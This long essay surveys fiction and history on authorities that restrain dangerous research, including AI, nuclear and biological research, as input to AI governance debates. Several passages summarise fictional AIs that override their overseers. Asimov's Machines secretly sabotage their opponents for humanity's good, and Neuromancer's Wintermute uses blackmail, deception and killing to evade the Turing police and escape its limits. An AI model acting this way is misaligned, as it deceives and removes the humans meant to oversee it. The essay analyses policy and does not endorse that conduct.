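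"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) portrays guardians more kindly, although they are not human. By the 2050s, four regional governments under a world co-ordinator have replaced nations, and giant computers called the Machines direct the economy. Small faults appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The co-ordinator suspects that members of an anti-machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, works out that the Machines have allowed for this and caused the faults themselves to make their opponents lose their positions. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. The co-ordinator is horrified, but Calvin thinks it wonderful that people can now avoid all conflicts.

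Reger reads this ending as an early sign of Asimov's belief in central authority. The ending depends on the Machines being right, because nobody can check their judgement or remove them. Asimov's later fiction is darker. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots allow a plot that will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable, because they believe this will drive people to settle the galaxy. They are following a new law that puts humanity as a whole above any individual. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls this law a doomsday clause, since it lets robots justify local atrocities for the greater good.

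The novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) makes a fuller case against guardians. Eternity is an organisation outside ordinary time that edits history to reduce suffering. Its staff look for the smallest change that will produce the result they want. In one case, a technician tampers with a machine for a few minutes, which makes a student miss a lecture. As a result, an invention arrives ten years late and a war never happens. Eternity keeps removing dangerous inventions in this way, along with spaceflight.

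A woman from the far future tells the technician that by the time people reach the stars, other species will have settled them, and humanity will lose its sense of purpose and die out. Each of Eternity's changes made people safer, but together they led to this extinction. The technician allows history to change so that Eternity never exists, although the new history will include a nuclear bomb in 1945.

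The guardians in this novel are mostly well-meaning and very well informed, but Asimov thinks such people will keep choosing safety because an invention's dangers are easier to see than the benefits lost by removing it. That is a reasonable worry about any regulator. But he settles the matter with a visitor who knows how both histories turn out, and real regulators and critics have no such witness. He also treats the bomb as a risk that people will survive. Advocates of an AI authority fear an invention that people would not survive, and Asimov's argument is much weaker in that case.

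In "The Dead Past" (1956), the state has a good reason to restrict research. It controls research through grants, punishes scientists who stray outside their specialism, and limits use of the chronoscope, a machine for viewing the past. Arnold Potterley, a historian who wants to study ancient Carthage, cannot get permission to use it, so he persuades a young physicist to work on the forbidden subject. The physicist finds a cheap way to build a chronoscope but learns that it cannot see back much more than a century, which makes it useless for studying Carthage.

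An official then explains that the state was hiding the chronoscope's power to spy on people. Because the past begins a fraction of a second ago, anyone who owns a chronoscope can watch anyone else, anywhere, almost as it happens. But the physicist's uncle has already sent the plans to several publicity outlets, so no one will have privacy anymore.

The officials are right about the danger, but their secrecy helps to defeat them. They cannot explain the ban without revealing what the machine can do, so Potterley takes it for petty bureaucracy and feels entitled to get round it. The machine is also cheap, so one leak is enough to put it in every home. Frontier AI is different on both points for now. Its supposed dangers are debated publicly, and training a model takes thousands of specialised chips. If better algorithms made training cheap, an authority would be in much the same position as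 Asimov's officials.

Outside his fiction, Asimov doubted that bans could last. De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, quote his claim that no culture has ever voluntarily given up an important technology because of its side effects. They point out an exception, the ban on chlorofluorocarbons. Asimov usually proposed answering a dangerous technology with more technology, as people answered the spear with the shield. But he did not favour unlimited use either. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Earth keeps robots out of its cities and stagnates, while the colonists who rely on robots for everything grow complacent and decline.

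Asimov was more hopeful about government. Reger cites a 1987 editorial in which he wrote that someone was bound to govern him, and that he would rather it were a distant bureaucrat than the neighbourhood bully. But real institutions disappointed him, and in 1975 he described the United Nations as a despicable forum for national ambitions. In his novels of the 1980s, the Foundation becomes a warmonger and Asimov turns against the idea of a second empire.

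### Did *Foundation* influence anyone?

Some well-known readers have said the books influenced them. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in The Guardian in 2012 that he grew up wanting to be Hari Seldon, and that economics was a poor substitute for psychohistory. Former US House Speaker Newt Gingrich wrote in *To Renew America* (1995) that Asimov had shaped his view of the future. He was especially taken with Seldon. Elon Musk told Rolling Stone in 2017 that he had learned from the books to act to prolong civilisation, make a dark age less likely and shorten one if it came. He has linked this lesson to his rocket company, SpaceX.

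These statements are good evidence that the books influenced three people's ambitions, but none of the three took the idea of an authority over research from the books. When Musk praised limits on machine intelligence in 2014, he credited Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

Asimov's influence on lawmakers is easier to document, but it comes from his robot stories. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. De Cooman and Petit report that the European Parliament referred to the laws in a 2017 resolution on robotics, and that a French legislator introduced a bill in 2020 to put them in the preamble to the constitution. They find this strange, because Asimov's stories are about how the laws fail. The laws also cover only how a robot should behave, not who may build one or how quickly.

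Nobody appears to have traced any proposal for an AI authority to *Foundation*, though writers have since drawn analogies with the series for their own purposes. Williams (2022), in *Framing the Future*, compares it with "foundation models", the large models on which developers build other AI products, to warn that such models could carry existing economic and legal assumptions into the future. The shared word is a coincidence, since researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021 because other systems are built on these models.

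The clearest use of *Foundation* in the debate over restraining technology is an argument against restraint. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, compares the United States today to a Seldon Crisis. Economic growth has been slow for two decades, and 69% of Americans believe the country's best days are behind it. In the novels, he writes, each crisis looks fatal although deeper forces are already leading towards recovery, and the greater danger is that fear will push people into rash mistakes. He believes that human inventiveness, now in the form of AI, is the deeper force at work today, so people should stay calm and let progress continue.

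Pethokoukis uses Asimov's novels to illustrate an opinion he already held. Two months earlier, in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he had said that he favoured continued AI progress and doubted that governments would do much to delay it. He gave practical reasons for the doubt, including political polarisation and competition with China.

The Foundation stories also differ from the debate over slowing AI in important ways. Seldon's followers can be patient because he has done the calculations and, within the story, they are nearly always right. Nobody has a comparable forecast for AI. Psychohistory works for huge populations, whereas the leaders of a few companies and governments largely decide how fast frontier AI advances. By Hardin's definition, a crisis arrives only when a single course of action remains, but in 2026 governments can still choose between racing, pacing and building up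 defences.

Hardin keeps his nerve, as Pethokoukis recommends, and refuses to act against Anacreon until he has no alternative. But he can wait safely only because his engineers have already fitted the cruiser with a switch that will stop it. The employees who wrote to the US government in 2026 similarly asked for help building the tools for a slowdown before anyone knew whether it would be necessary.

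## What other authorities did fiction imagine, and did they influence policy?

Asimov's Foundation holds power because it understands machines that its neighbours can only operate. Authorities in other novels use blunter methods, such as destroying machines, monopolising a decisive weapon or arresting inventors. Most of these authorities fail or become tyrannical, often because of problems that the designers of a real one would also face.

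### Bans on machines that already exist

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country without modern machinery. His watch alarms the local magistrate, who shows him a museum of broken machines. About 400 years earlier, the country had been more advanced than Victorian England. Then a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would evolve until they replaced people. He feared how quickly machines were improving, rather than any machine of his own day. He was not reassured that they showed little sign of consciousness, because the same had once been true of animals.

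The professor won the argument. The Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and made it a serious crime to invent anything else. They chose 271 after years of arguing over the mangle, a device that washerwomen used to press laundry, and the figure was just large enough to ban it. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country. The mangle is a joke, but anyone who limits a steadily improving technology has the same difficulty choosing a cutoff. Negotiators who set a ceiling on training compute could easily settle on a figure that reflects bargaining more than danger.

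Butler recalled in a later preface that *Erewhon* grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The article ended by demanding the destruction of every machine. Butler was a satirist, and the Erewhonians also treat illness as a crime, so probably few readers took the ban as a recommendation.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that Sci Phi Journal traces to Butler. The revolt lasted 93 years, by the dates in the novel's glossary. Its chief commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and the penalty for using such a machine is death, as *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* notes. Herbert describes no inspectors or licences, and the ban survives because almost everyone regards it as sacred.

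Under Herbert's ban, people must do the work that computers once did. Human calculators called Mentats advise the noble houses, and navigators guide starships with the help of spice, a drug that comes from a single planet. The ban removes computers as a source of concentrated power, but it helps make control of spice a new one, because the whole economy depends on that planet. The hero becomes emperor by threatening to destroy the supply.

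The revolt had more to do with how people used machines than with machines rebelling. A character in *Dune* explains that people had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". *The Gods of Logic* (Labatut, 2024) draws on one of Herbert's later novels to argue that the revolt also targeted a machinelike attitude in people, who had let devices make judgements they should have made themselves.

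### Monopolies on a decisive weapon

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, scientists learn to release atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, and found a world government that claims all the material for making bombs. A Balkan king hides a few bombs and sends aircraft to kill the new government's council, but the council's forces shoot down the aircraft and find the remaining bombs. The authority succeeds only because the war has already discredited the governments that might have resisted it. Advocates of an AI authority want to create one before a catastrophe, while national governments still have power and reasons to keep it.

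Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in 1941, four years before the first atomic bombs. In the story, an American military project led by Clyde Manning produces a radioactive dust that can kill everyone in a city. Britain drops it on Berlin and ends the war. Manning sees that other industrial countries will soon be able to make the dust and that there is no defence against it. The United States uses threats to disarm the rest of the world and fights a four-day war against a rival that has made its own dust. It creates a Peace Patrol, whose aircraft are the only ones allowed to carry the weapon.

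Manning tries to keep the patrol neutral by never stationing its members over their own countries. But the president who supported him dies, and the successor wants to bring the patrol under American control. Because of the stationing rule, Manning has foreign crews who are willing to threaten his own capital. He sends their aircraft over Washington and becomes dictator of the world. He does not want the job and has no idea who could safely inherit it.

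In Vernor Vinge's *The Peace War* (1984), researchers at a laboratory discover how to enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere, and the laboratory's administrators use the spheres to remove armies and governments. The administrators call themselves the Peace Authority, rule for about 50 years, and ban energy-intensive technology and most biological research. One of the heroes, a boy named Wili, has a wasting disease that only the outlawed biologists can treat.

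The Peace Authority tolerates small electronic devices because they use so little power. Independent tinkerers improve them until their computers are far better than the Authority's own, and the original inventor of the spheres works out how to make one with a fraction of the energy, which gives the rebels a portable version of the Authority's weapon. The Authority had measured danger by energy use, as regulators now propose to measure it by compute, and it did not notice when people learned to build more capable technology that used less energy.

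### Police for inventors

Larry Niven's stories about the ARM, a United Nations police force, portray more routine control. The ARM's officers hunt dealers in stolen organs, enforce limits on births, and suppress inventions that could become weapons or upset the balance of power. In "ARM" (1975), a detective investigates the death of an inventor whose last machine speeds up time inside a small field, the sort of device the force is meant to suppress.

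In Niven's wider history of the future, the ARM succeeds for so long that humanity becomes peaceful and forgets how to fight. In "The Warriors" (1966), hostile aliens find a human spaceship and learn by telepathy that the crew have no weapons. The crew survive by turning their ship's drive, a giant laser, on the attackers. A force that suppresses weapons research protects people from each other but leaves them exposed to anyone outside its jurisdiction. Opponents of an AI pause have the same worry about countries that refuse to join.

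William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) comes closest to the current proposals because its Turing police regulate AI itself. They keep a registry of AIs and operate across borders under international treaties. They also enforce what amounts to a ban on recursive self-improvement, since every AI has a built-in device that the police will use to destroy it as soon as it starts to make itself smarter.

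The Turing police in *Neuromancer* fail because the AI has human help. Wintermute, which belongs to a rich family, wants to merge with a second AI and escape its limits. It cannot remove those limits itself, so it recruits a hacker, a mercenary and others through payment, blackmail and deception. Three Turing agents arrest the hacker, and Wintermute kills them by taking control of gardening robots. The family's matriarch had built the AIs with something like this merger in mind. A real authority would have the same weakness if it inspected models and chips but ignored the people who might want a forbidden system to exist.

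### The physicist who read Wells

In *Reminiscences* (1968), Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, gave an unusually direct account of how a novel affected a decision about dangerous research. He recalled reading *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. It made a great impression on him, but he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction".

In September 1933, Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he realised how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, starting a chain reaction. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in the spring of 1934. He said he did not want it to become public because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. The only way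 to keep the patent secret was to assign it to the government, so he gave it to the British Admiralty, and it remained unpublished until 1949.

Szilard told this story about 25 years later, and he may have remembered his motive as simpler than it was. In a 1957 letter, he attributed the secrecy to his conviction that a chain reaction could cause violent explosions, and the passage does not mention Wells. But the two explanations are compatible, and he referred to the novel elsewhere. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft of his recollections, he wrote that when he heard in January 1939 that uranium fission had been discovered, he said to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!"

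H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* showed Leo Szilard what a weapon based on nuclear physics could do, which gave him a reason for caution before any such weapon existed. The novel did not give him the physics or start him looking for it, and he did not credit it with a plan for government. He found it vivid and realistic up to the destruction of the cities, but "a little, shall I say, utopian" from the Brissago conference onwards. His own response was secrecy, which he later urged on other physicists.

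### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened nationwide. In the film, a teenager dials into the North American Aerospace Defense Command's computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reports that Reagan recounted the plot to officials and members of Congress four days later and asked his top general whether it could happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was "much worse than you think". On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

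The film's screenwriters doubted that a military computer would accept outside calls, so they asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that networks were insecure. Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. According to Kaplan, the film brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time.

Government papers suggest the film played a smaller role. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), comes with a CIA routing sheet dated September 7, 1983. The sheet describes the draft as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, with its scope significantly changed by the addition of computers, and does not mention *WarGames*. The working group first met on August 29, less than three months after Reagan asked his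 question, which fits Kaplan's account. But in 1982, Congress's auditors had already called for clearer rules on protecting sensitive computer data. The film probably drew Reagan's attention to a problem that specialists were already trying to solve.

The film helped to create an authority, but the dispute that followed over its scope and who should run it matters more for the design of one. The directive put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting American computer systems. Reed (1985), in *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, told Congress on behalf of its auditors that the directive was a step in the right direction. But it covered "sensitive" unclassified information without defining it, and could have extended to flight safety or monetary policy. Defence agencies also held 10 of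 the 22 seats on the committee that would write the detailed rules. Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving this role to an agency that was barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his law overriding the directive. Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, writes that computer security then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

Science fiction writers also influenced Reagan in person. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that the novelist Jerry Pournelle organised a council of writers and aerospace experts soon after Reagan's election, and that Niven hosted it. Reagan used language from the council's reports in his 1983 speech proposing a shield against nuclear missiles. The government spent billions of dollars on the shield with little success, and Asimov was among the writers who called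 it technically impossible. The novelists influenced this policy through lobbying, not through Niven's stories about suppressing weapons.

### Does fiction change public opinion?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and explained their results in Good Authority. They gave people a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer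 robots" affected people's views.

Across the whole sample, neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the keenest fans. But people who already distrusted such weapons may have chosen to watch films about them. The experiment also could not show what Americans would think if *The Terminator* had never existed. The film's images are so familiar that a reminder may have added nothing for most people.

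Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the audience and the story. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a nationally representative American panel and found that watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only under some conditions. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian fiction increased support for radical and even violent political action. The government is often the villain in such stories, so this effect could make people more willing to resist an authority as well as to demand one.

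In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked instead at what people can imagine. They interviewed 60 non-technical students in Budapest, in one round before chatbots became common and another after. The students easily described a terrible future with AI, and about a third used a film as shorthand. One said, "Like the Matrix!" When they tried to picture a good future, they offered brief hopes about better healthcare or safer work. Few expected the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might. The interviews cannot prove that films made bad futures easier to describe, but they suggest that fiction may affect which futures people can discuss in detail without changing what they predict.

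A resemblance to science fiction can even make a campaigner's warnings less persuasive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on warnings about AI. In the first, the script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants regarded talk of future dangers as conjecture or fearmongering. In the second, the pollsters replaced those references with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the new script was considerably more persuasive. This was not a controlled experiment, since different people may have attended each round, but it suggests that describing a real accident made the danger more believable than citing famous names did.

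None of these studies tested whether a story about AI makes people want an authority that can halt research. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons might prefer a treaty, a boycott or a ban on one product, so even clear evidence that stories affect fear would not show that they affect support for such an authority.

### *Dune* as a political reference

Frank Herbert's *Dune* has a clearer place in the AI debate than any other novel about restraining AI. Musk praised Herbert's limits on machine intelligence in 2014, but he helped to found OpenAI the following year and later started xAI. In 2023, Michael Cuenco called for a jihad against AI in an essay in the magazine Compact, modeled on the novel's revolt against thinking machines.

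By 2026, opponents of restraint were also using the reference. Pethokoukis could ask for less *Dune* and more *Foundation* in a headline because enough readers would recognise *Dune* as shorthand for banning AI. James Poulos, who wrote the technology book *Human Forever*, says in Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* that people have asked him since 2021 when the real jihad will begin. Some assumed he supported one, but he does not, and he fears that Herbert's story tempts people to repeat its characters' mistakes.

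These writers took a name and a commandment from *Dune*, but a regulator could not act on either. The commandment does not define "the likeness of a human mind" and includes no condition for ending the ban. People also mean different things by the slogan. Some object to a few companies gaining power through AI, which is close to what Herbert wrote. Others fear that AI will seize power for itself, which is closer to the later prequels by his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, in which humans fight robot overlords.

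### Do such stories mislead?

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argued in The New York Times that tales of killer robots are a dangerous guide to AI, because stories influence how people decide such systems should operate. Stories need an enemy readers can picture, which a murderous machine provides more easily than a biased hiring program or a slow loss of skill. Fiction can also make a ban look easy. Butler and Herbert set their bans long before their stories begin, so readers learn little about how anyone searched workshops, compensated owners or dealt with countries that refused.

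But novelists also imagine how institutions could fail under pressure, which official plans often don't do. Heinlein asked who would control the people in charge of a weapon before anyone had built it, and Vinge showed how a rule can become useless while everyone obeys it. Neither story depends on a malicious machine. A planner could check whether a proposed treaty would prevent such a plot, for instance by asking how the authority would respond if its founding government tried to take it over.

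Plots of this kind are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how common those weaknesses are. Novelists need something to go wrong, so they have little reason to write about an inspectorate that does its job for 40 years without incident.

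## What happened when earlier research was restrained?

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have tried to hold back research that they or their governments thought dangerous. Scientists have postponed particular experiments several times, for months or years, usually when few people wanted to do them and nobody lost much by waiting. Restraints that rivals had strong reasons to break mostly failed. The most ambitious of them, an American plan to put atomic energy under a single world authority, never came into force.

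### The fission papers

In 1939, Leo Szilard, who had kept his patent on the chain reaction secret, tried to persuade other physicists to withhold their work too. They had just learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and several laboratories were racing to find out. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest group in Paris, that a chain reaction could lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing. In March, experiments in New York and Paris both found the extra neutrons.

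Szilard and a few other émigré physicists suggested a compromise. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who came first, but the editors would not print them. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with it. Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported related results. The Americans then released their own papers, and on April 22 Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting atom gives off. Within days, German physicists had written to two government departments in Berlin about the uses of uranium.

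A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Szilard withheld a paper on building a reactor from uranium and carbon, and Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in one. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium for American journals, and authors complied. By then, most of the physicists outside Germany who could do such work wanted the same side to win the war, and the German occupation had broken up the group in Paris. German physicists later measured graphite themselves and got a misleading result, probably because their samples were impure. They turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi's measurement might have corrected their mistake.

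Even successful secrecy can give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy and its lessons for technologies such as AI, describes a similar case from 1945. The official American account of the bomb project mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" that had affected the reactors at Hanford. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the passage removed from the second edition, and Soviet readers found the deletion by comparing the two editions. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would give its rivals a similar clue.

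### An authority that would own the dangerous work

After Hiroshima, scientists' groups campaigned for "international control" of atomic energy, and for a time the US government adopted the idea. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. In March they produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would have these functions:

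- It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and keep surveying the world for new deposits.
- It would build and run all plants that could produce material for bombs, and would take over the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge.
- It would do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of a new route to a bomb.
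- It would license safer activities, such as small research reactors, and lease the fuel for them. Its engineers would visit these reactors to give advice and would inspect them at the same time.

The consultants had rejected a simpler scheme in which each country would run its own nuclear industry under inspection. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national mine or reactor would have to work out what the owner intended to do with the product. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would have to find it but not prove a motive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the opening of such a mine as a "red light".

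The consultants also objected that good scientists would not want to work for a body that only policed other people, and that such a body would soon know too little to recognise a new way of breaking the rules. An authority that did advanced research could attract better staff and would understand what it was looking for. It would also be dangerous if a government captured it, so the consultants wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. Then, if the system broke down and each country seized what was on its own soil, none would have a decisive lead.

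The scheme relied on the fact that nobody could make atomic explosives or power on a large scale without uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could do the same job. The consultants also expected the Authority to lease out "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible. If governments had accepted the plan, the Authority would have handed out material more dangerous than its rules assumed. An AI authority could make the same mistake by exempting a class of models that experts wrongly thought harmless.

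### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous plants but left more mining and refining to private companies. He also added rules on enforcement, which the consultants had said little about.

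Baruch's speech of June 14, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The offences included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment in the Security Council, and Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for these offences. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

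Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this criticism and add that Baruch had stressed the issue to the American public so often that he could no longer easily compromise on it.

The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the system of control was working, but a survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium, would come near the beginning. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to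 go on.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once controls work | Destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | International, for listed offences | Under each country's own laws |
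| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Remains in force |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | Countries keep them |

Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet Union proposed the Gromyko Plan largely as propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it. By mid-1946, the American government had also lost hope of an agreement and kept negotiating mainly to ensure the Soviet Union was blamed.

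At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American proposals. Poland abstained, and Gromyko said, "I am not taking part in this discussion." The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and it soon failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

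### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for so many reasons that removing one or two would not have saved it. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials saw no need to hurry. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, which made delay look safe, although two of the government's senior scientists had correctly estimated in 1944 that a rival could do it in about four.

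Inspection was also a problem, and better diplomacy could not have solved it. Inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would have revealed to American bombers where Soviet factories were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any level of inspection could have satisfied both governments. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military equality between the two countries or a more accommodating successor to Stalin in 1945.

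A scientific adviser who had worked on the negotiations was more optimistic in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). He noted that a 1947 Soviet proposal resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thought that if countries had agreed on something similar in 1948, they could have slowed the arms race considerably or even avoided it. But Stalin was already close to having a bomb by then, and an agreement would have required him to stop just before he caught up.

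For people who want an authority over AI, the most encouraging part of this history is that governments took the plan seriously. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially offered to give it up to an international body with unprecedented powers. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a disruptive technology and a sense of crisis can make radical proposals politically possible, but they also find that support for such proposals can be shallow. Senior politicians backed international control when it was popular or when they expected the other side to make the concessions, and withdrew their support when they would have had to make concessions themselves.

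While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, several American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States at least to threaten war. So a campaign to prevent an arms race can lead people to argue for starting a war if negotiation fails and they still believe the danger is intolerable.

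This is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore give more weight to how officials behaved during the negotiations than to the result.

### What the atomic agency got instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. It does not run mines, enrichment plants or power stations, and it cannot forbid a country to build them. Its inspectors visit plants that countries operate themselves, the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had rejected. If they find a serious violation, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where the great powers still have a veto.

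At first the agency could inspect only projects that it had helped or that governments had asked it to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required countries without nuclear weapons to accept agency inspection of all their nuclear material, while five countries that already had such weapons kept them. In practice, the inspectors mostly checked the sites and materials that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had pursued a secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to sign it.

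Despite these limits, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials in the 1960s expected. The agency deserves only part of the credit. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* attributes the success of non-proliferation more to political pressure than to legal restrictions, and also to the difficulty of obtaining the raw materials and key components. Pressure failed with North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are invoking an agency that inspects and reports but cannot order a halt.

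### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Biologists have paused research more often than physicists, usually without a law or treaty. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the virus's genes, and he postponed the experiment. New methods soon made it easy for other laboratories to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA.

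In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said that everyone complied.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with precautions that increased with how risky an experiment seemed, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend only on physical barriers and careful staff. A few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health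 (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grantees had to follow. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that most of the work was much safer than people had feared.

The pause was easy for those who took part because they belonged to a small community that depended on the same few funders, they expected to resume within months, and almost nobody was selling anything made with the technique. Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize it, was not founded until 1976. The participants also set their own agenda, which concentrated on accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics objected that the people writing the rules wanted to do the research. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were not satisfied, and their city council halted the riskier experiments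 at Harvard and MIT for several months while a citizens' panel studied them.

Influenza researchers paused some of their own experiments in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On January 20, a group of 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, to give governments and the public time to discuss them. They kept the pause going until January 2013, then ended it in countries that had settled their safety rules. During the pause, the board dropped its objection after the papers were revised, and both journals published them.

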